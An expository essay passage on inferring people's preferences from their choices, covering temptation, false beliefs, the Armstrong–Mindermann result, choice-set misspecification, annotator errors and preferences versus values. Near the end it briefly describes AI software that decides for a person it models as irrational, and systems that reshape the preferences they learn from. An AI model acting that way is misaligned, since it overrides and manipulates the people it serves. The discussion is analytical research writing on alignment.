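False beliefs add another explanation. Suppose a stranger takes Beth's detour past the noodle shop, which is closed today, and ends up at the café. She may have been avoiding donuts, or she may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed. Say that strangers are equally likely to favour noodles or the café, and equally likely to believe the shop is open or to know that it isn't. Those who favour noodles and believe the shop is open take this route 90% of the time, and everyone else takes it 10% of the time. Given the route, the probability that she favours noodles is 83%.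 An analyst who assumed she knew about the closure would leave it at 50%, and one who looked only at where she ate would conclude that she prefers the café.

Evans and colleagues compared their model with human judgement in three experiments. In the first, 120 people saw the walker choose the café twice and then rated explanations of Alice's or Beth's route. They gave the highest ratings to explanations in which the walker gave in to temptation or avoided it. In the second, 31 people explained Alice's route and 40 explained Beth's in their own words, without seeing any earlier choices. Both the people and the model favoured explanations based on false beliefs or ordinary preferences over temptation, which requires the utilities to lie in a narrow range.

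The third experiment tested whether people infer tastes as the model does. Fifty participants saw someone eat donuts on two occasions and take the detour to the café on a third. The model gave a 59% probability that this person prefers the café, and 54% of the participants judged that the person does. A model that doesn't account for temptation infers a preference for donuts.

The third result is less certain than reported. The paper gives a 95% margin of 7 percentage points for the 54%, but with one answer each from 50 people the margin would be about 14 points. The participants may have been evenly split. The experiments still show that observers, who already expect some noise in other people's choices, also consider temptation and ignorance. They can't show that these explanations are correct, because the walkers are imaginary. Evans and colleagues call for a better standard than human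 judgement.

### Any tastes can explain any behaviour

Evans and colleagues decided in advance which biases a person might have. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer could infer without deciding this in advance. They divided a person into a reward function, which contains the utilities, and a planner, which is whatever turns utilities into actions. They also assumed that the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so further observation could not help.

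Their first theorem states that any utilities whatsoever are compatible with the behaviour, given a suitable planner. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the utilities and simply produce the observed behaviour. Here are four explanations of Alice that all predict every step she will ever take:

| Alice's utilities | Alice's planner |
|---|---|
| The café is worth more than donuts | Gives in to nearby temptations |
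| 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Always takes the action with the highest immediate utility |
| 0 for everything | Ignores utilities and does what Alice does |
| The first row's utilities with the signs reversed | Reverses the signs again, then plans as in the first row |

The last row has a counterpart in the logit. If 88% of a person's choices go to A, the usual estimate is that A's utility is 2 higher than B's, with the scale σ set to 1. But a utility difference of −2 with a σ of −1 gives the same 88%, and it describes a person who tends to choose what they like less. An analyst who sets σ to 1 is therefore fixing the unit of measurement and also assuming that people tend to choose what they prefer.

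One might hope to reject the strange explanations because they are needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it, and argue that this does not help:

1. A planner and a set of utilities together generate the behaviour, so no explanation can be much shorter than a program for the behaviour itself.
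2. The explanations in the second and third rows consist of that program plus a few lines, so they are close to the shortest possible.
3. Reversing an explanation only adds two minus signs, so the true utilities and their opposites are about equally simple.
4. The true explanation is probably longer than those in the second and third rows, because it has to specify the size of every bias. It must say, for example, why hearing an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

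The first three steps hold for any reasonable programming language, though one could invent a language in which the true explanation is a single character. The fourth is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support by pointing out that people disagree about what is rational, across cultures and even with their own earlier judgements. But the third step alone shows that an observer cannot use simplicity to determine whether Alice wants what she pursues or its opposite.

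### Which assumptions are enough?

Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that the problem might be solved with enough data and a few normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what counts as reasonable behaviour. People judge each other's wishes and mistakes every day and often agree, so they must share some assumptions of this kind.

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested whether a model can learn people's biases from their behavior. Their example is a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. An observer who doesn't know that people tend to underestimate how long work takes might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night. The researchers trained a neural network to imitate how a person plans, instead of listing such biases. They assumed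 that a person plans the same way on similar tasks, and also either that the person is close to optimal or that the observer already knows the person's utilities on some of the tasks.

Either addition rules out the reversed explanation. In simulations on small grids, learning the planner could give better estimates of the utilities than assuming the wrong bias. But the network planned imprecisely, and the resulting errors far outweighed the gain. Shah and colleagues conclude that, for the foreseeable future, systems will need some built-in knowledge of human biases.

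Knowing a person's utilities on some tasks helps only if the person plans the same way on the others. The choices between $100 and $110 imply that k is above 0.1 per day, if utility is proportional to money. But they are weak evidence of how someone discounts a donut over the next five minutes. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different kinds of task.

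Another candidate is resource rationality, the assumption that people make good use of limited time and mental effort. Habits, for example, save the effort of planning. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) suggests that this assumption may avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because it favours planners that make sense for a creature with limited computation. It also gives more weight to decisions that people thought about for longer. Armstrong and Mindermann had already objected that the idea is extremely hard to apply and that it treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's. Resource rationality is itself a normative assumption, so it is consistent with the theorem, which shows that some such assumption is needed.

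Evidence other than choices also requires assumptions. As *What are biases, anyway?* points out, relying on what people say they want assumes their reports are accurate, just as relying on their actions assumes they are rational. Looking inside the decision process could help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player who calls a confident opponent's bet. She may want the money and think her cards will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and take his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. If she were a computer program, researchers could check whether she calculates the odds from the cards or from his manner. With a human brain, they would first have to work out what each signal means.

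A correct model of a bias can even make inference easier. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), two rewards lie near a hole. A rational person stays away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so we can't tell from their behaviour which one they want. An overly optimistic person heads for the larger reward, which reveals their preference. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reports that the same research found that a wrong model of behaviour can lead to large errors in the inferred utilities, but that these errors can shrink as the model improves.

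Modest assumptions can therefore determine the sign of a person's utilities, and a good model of a well-understood bias can correct for it, but neither determines what counts as a bias. *Three anchorings* describes three situations in which somebody pays more for one chocolate than for another because of a single detail. The detail is clearly a bias in the first situation and clearly a matter of taste in the third. The second is debatable, and knowing the prices doesn't help to decide it.

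### When the analyst assumes the wrong options

A person may also choose well from a different set of options than the analyst assumes, like the commuter whose car was at the garage. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging caught his eye, and never notices a cheaper, larger packet. A robot that assumes he saw both will conclude that he likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

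In a mixed logit, an oversight like this can look like a difference in taste. Suppose every shopper's utility for the cheap packet is 2 higher than for the flashy one, but half of them don't notice the cheap one. The flashy packet then gets 56% of sales, and a plain logit estimates its utility as 0.24 higher than the cheap one's. If the same shoppers overlook the cheap packet every week, a latent class model will fit two types of people, one with a strong preference for flashy packaging. Repeated choices, which helped to separate taste from noise in earlier sections, make this false conclusion look more certain.

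Freedman and colleagues used four simulated grids containing lava to test different kinds of error in a robot's list of the routes a person could choose from. A simulated person showed the robot the best route on the person's own list, and the robot inferred the person's utilities as if the route had been chosen from a different list. They measured regret, the utility the robot lost compared with a robot given the correct list.

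| Robot's list compared with the person's | Is the best route on the person's list? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out some of the person's routes | Yes | 0.04 |
| Adds extra routes | Yes | −0.04 |
| Leaves out some and adds others | Yes | −0.001 |
| Adds extra routes | No | 0.228 |
| Leaves out some and adds others | No | 2.059 |

The median regret was 0 in every row, so the wrong list often made no difference. The high average in the last row comes from a few cases with very high regret, up to 24.7. This can happen when the person picks the better of two bad routes, but the other routes on the robot's list are all better than the one picked. The robot then treats the person's choice as a choice of the worst route on its list, and infers that the person prefers long routes through lava.

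The first two rows cancel exactly. Freedman and colleagues prove that regret averages zero if the person would choose the same route from either list and the two lists are as likely to be swapped as not. That symmetry is unlikely outside a simulation, because the person and the analyst tend to overlook different things.

They recommend assuming a long list of options because this makes the last row less likely. But their own example of a realistic bias shows the limits of this advice. In a fifth grid, the person considered only routes that ended at the square marked "goal", while the robot also allowed for a route that avoided both the lava and the goal. The robot's regret was 0.666 even though its list was longer than the person's, as recommended. A long list is less likely to omit something the person considered, but more likely to include something they never thought of.

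### Mistakes that annotators share

The people who compare answers for chatbot developers can overlook things in the same way. Suppose one answer is correct and another is confident but contains a false claim. The 30% of annotators who notice the false claim value the correct answer 2 higher than the confident one. The 70% who don't check value the confident answer 1 higher. The confident answer wins 55% of comparisons and gets a reward 0.19 higher, even if every annotator would reject it after checking the claim. Hiring more annotators of the same kind would only make the 0.19 estimate more precise.

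Asking annotators the same question twice does not reveal whether they missed a false claim. Someone who misses it both times gives the same answer both times, and a model that treats consistent disagreement as a difference in values will count this as a preference for confident answers. A chatbot personalised with that model would then give that person more false claims. To detect the problem, a developer needs other evidence, such as a second judgement after the annotator has seen a fact-check.

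Some mistakes fade with experience. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study what an observer can infer about someone who is still finding out what they like, such as a new user of a film service. They prove results for two kinds of learner.

The first kind of learner makes mistakes that become negligible on average over time. An observer can soon recommend nearly as well as the learner chooses, by suggesting whatever the learner picked last. But no method can reliably recover this learner's utilities, because someone who ends up watching only thrillers may like them slightly more than comedies or much more.

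The second kind of chooser learns what they like but keeps choosing with logit noise. Here the observer can recover the utilities from the log-odds of the choices, because the early mistakes matter less as choices accumulate. Suppose a user's utility for thrillers is 1 higher than for comedies, but the user picks at random for the first 20 films. The estimated difference is about 0.78 after 100 films and 0.98 after 1,000. This works only if the observer knows the amount of noise and the user's beliefs about their own tastes approach the truth. Neither condition holds for an annotator who never learns which claims were false.

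The observer may also be a language model, which can have its own bias. The models that Liu and colleagues tested in 2024 predicted that people would gamble more rationally than people actually do. An assistant with this bias would tend to interpret a user's mistakes as preferences.

### Preferences and values

Even an analyst who solved all these problems would know only what a person prefers, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are not the same as values. A preference ranks two options but doesn't include the reason for the ranking, which makes it hard to predict how the person would want it applied to something new. Three people may choose the vegetarian café equally often, one for the sake of animals, one for their health and one because it is cheap, and these different reasons will lead them to disagree about leather shoes.

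An analyst can add features to the model to capture such reasons, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think many evaluative concepts are too complex to treat as features. To judge whether an answer is helpful, for example, a person has to work out what the asker was trying to do and whether the answer brought them closer to doing it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling decisions in three stages. A person evaluates the options by several separate standards, weighs the standards against each other where possible, and then decides. In this model, people construct many of their preferences in the second stage, in a particular context, which may partly explain why they reverse their verdicts on the same kidney patients.

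Sometimes people cannot compare their options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone who must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may think that neither option is better, but also that the two are not equally good. If forced to choose, they may pick each half the time, and a logit model will then assign the options equal utilities. Adding a small bonus to one option can distinguish this case from true indifference. If the options were equally good and there was little noise, an extra $100 would decide the matter, but it would hardly help someone who cannot compare freedom with security.

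Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that an AI system should follow standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people it affects should agree on these standards. They would reserve learned rewards for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade off one value against another.

A defender of choice data can accept much of this. Forecasters did not need to know why commuters disliked buses to predict how many would take the train. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that utilities are compact and that the assumption behind them has been very successful in economics, and Armstrong and Mindermann say the assumption is often an acceptable approximation. The alternatives also depend on human judgements. Finding out which standards people accept requires asking them, and their answers will be noisy, biased and limited to the options they thought of.

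People's choices can also show which of their desires they endorse. Beth walks further to avoid the donut store, and a smoker may pay for a course on quitting. An analyst whose model allows for temptation can treat both choices as evidence about what these people want on reflection.

There is also a political argument for staying close to people's actual choices. Armstrong and Mindermann show that software that models a person as irrational can often score better, by its own estimate of that person's utilities, if it decides for them. A developer who corrects for every supposed bias may end up imposing their own idea of a good life.

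The defence is weakest when the system influences the choices it learns from. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form preferences partly through interaction with AI systems, so a measure of satisfied preferences cannot distinguish a system that respects people's wishes from one that changes those wishes. If a navigation app sent Alice past more donut stores, she would buy more donuts, and each one would count as a satisfied preference under a model fitted to her purchases.
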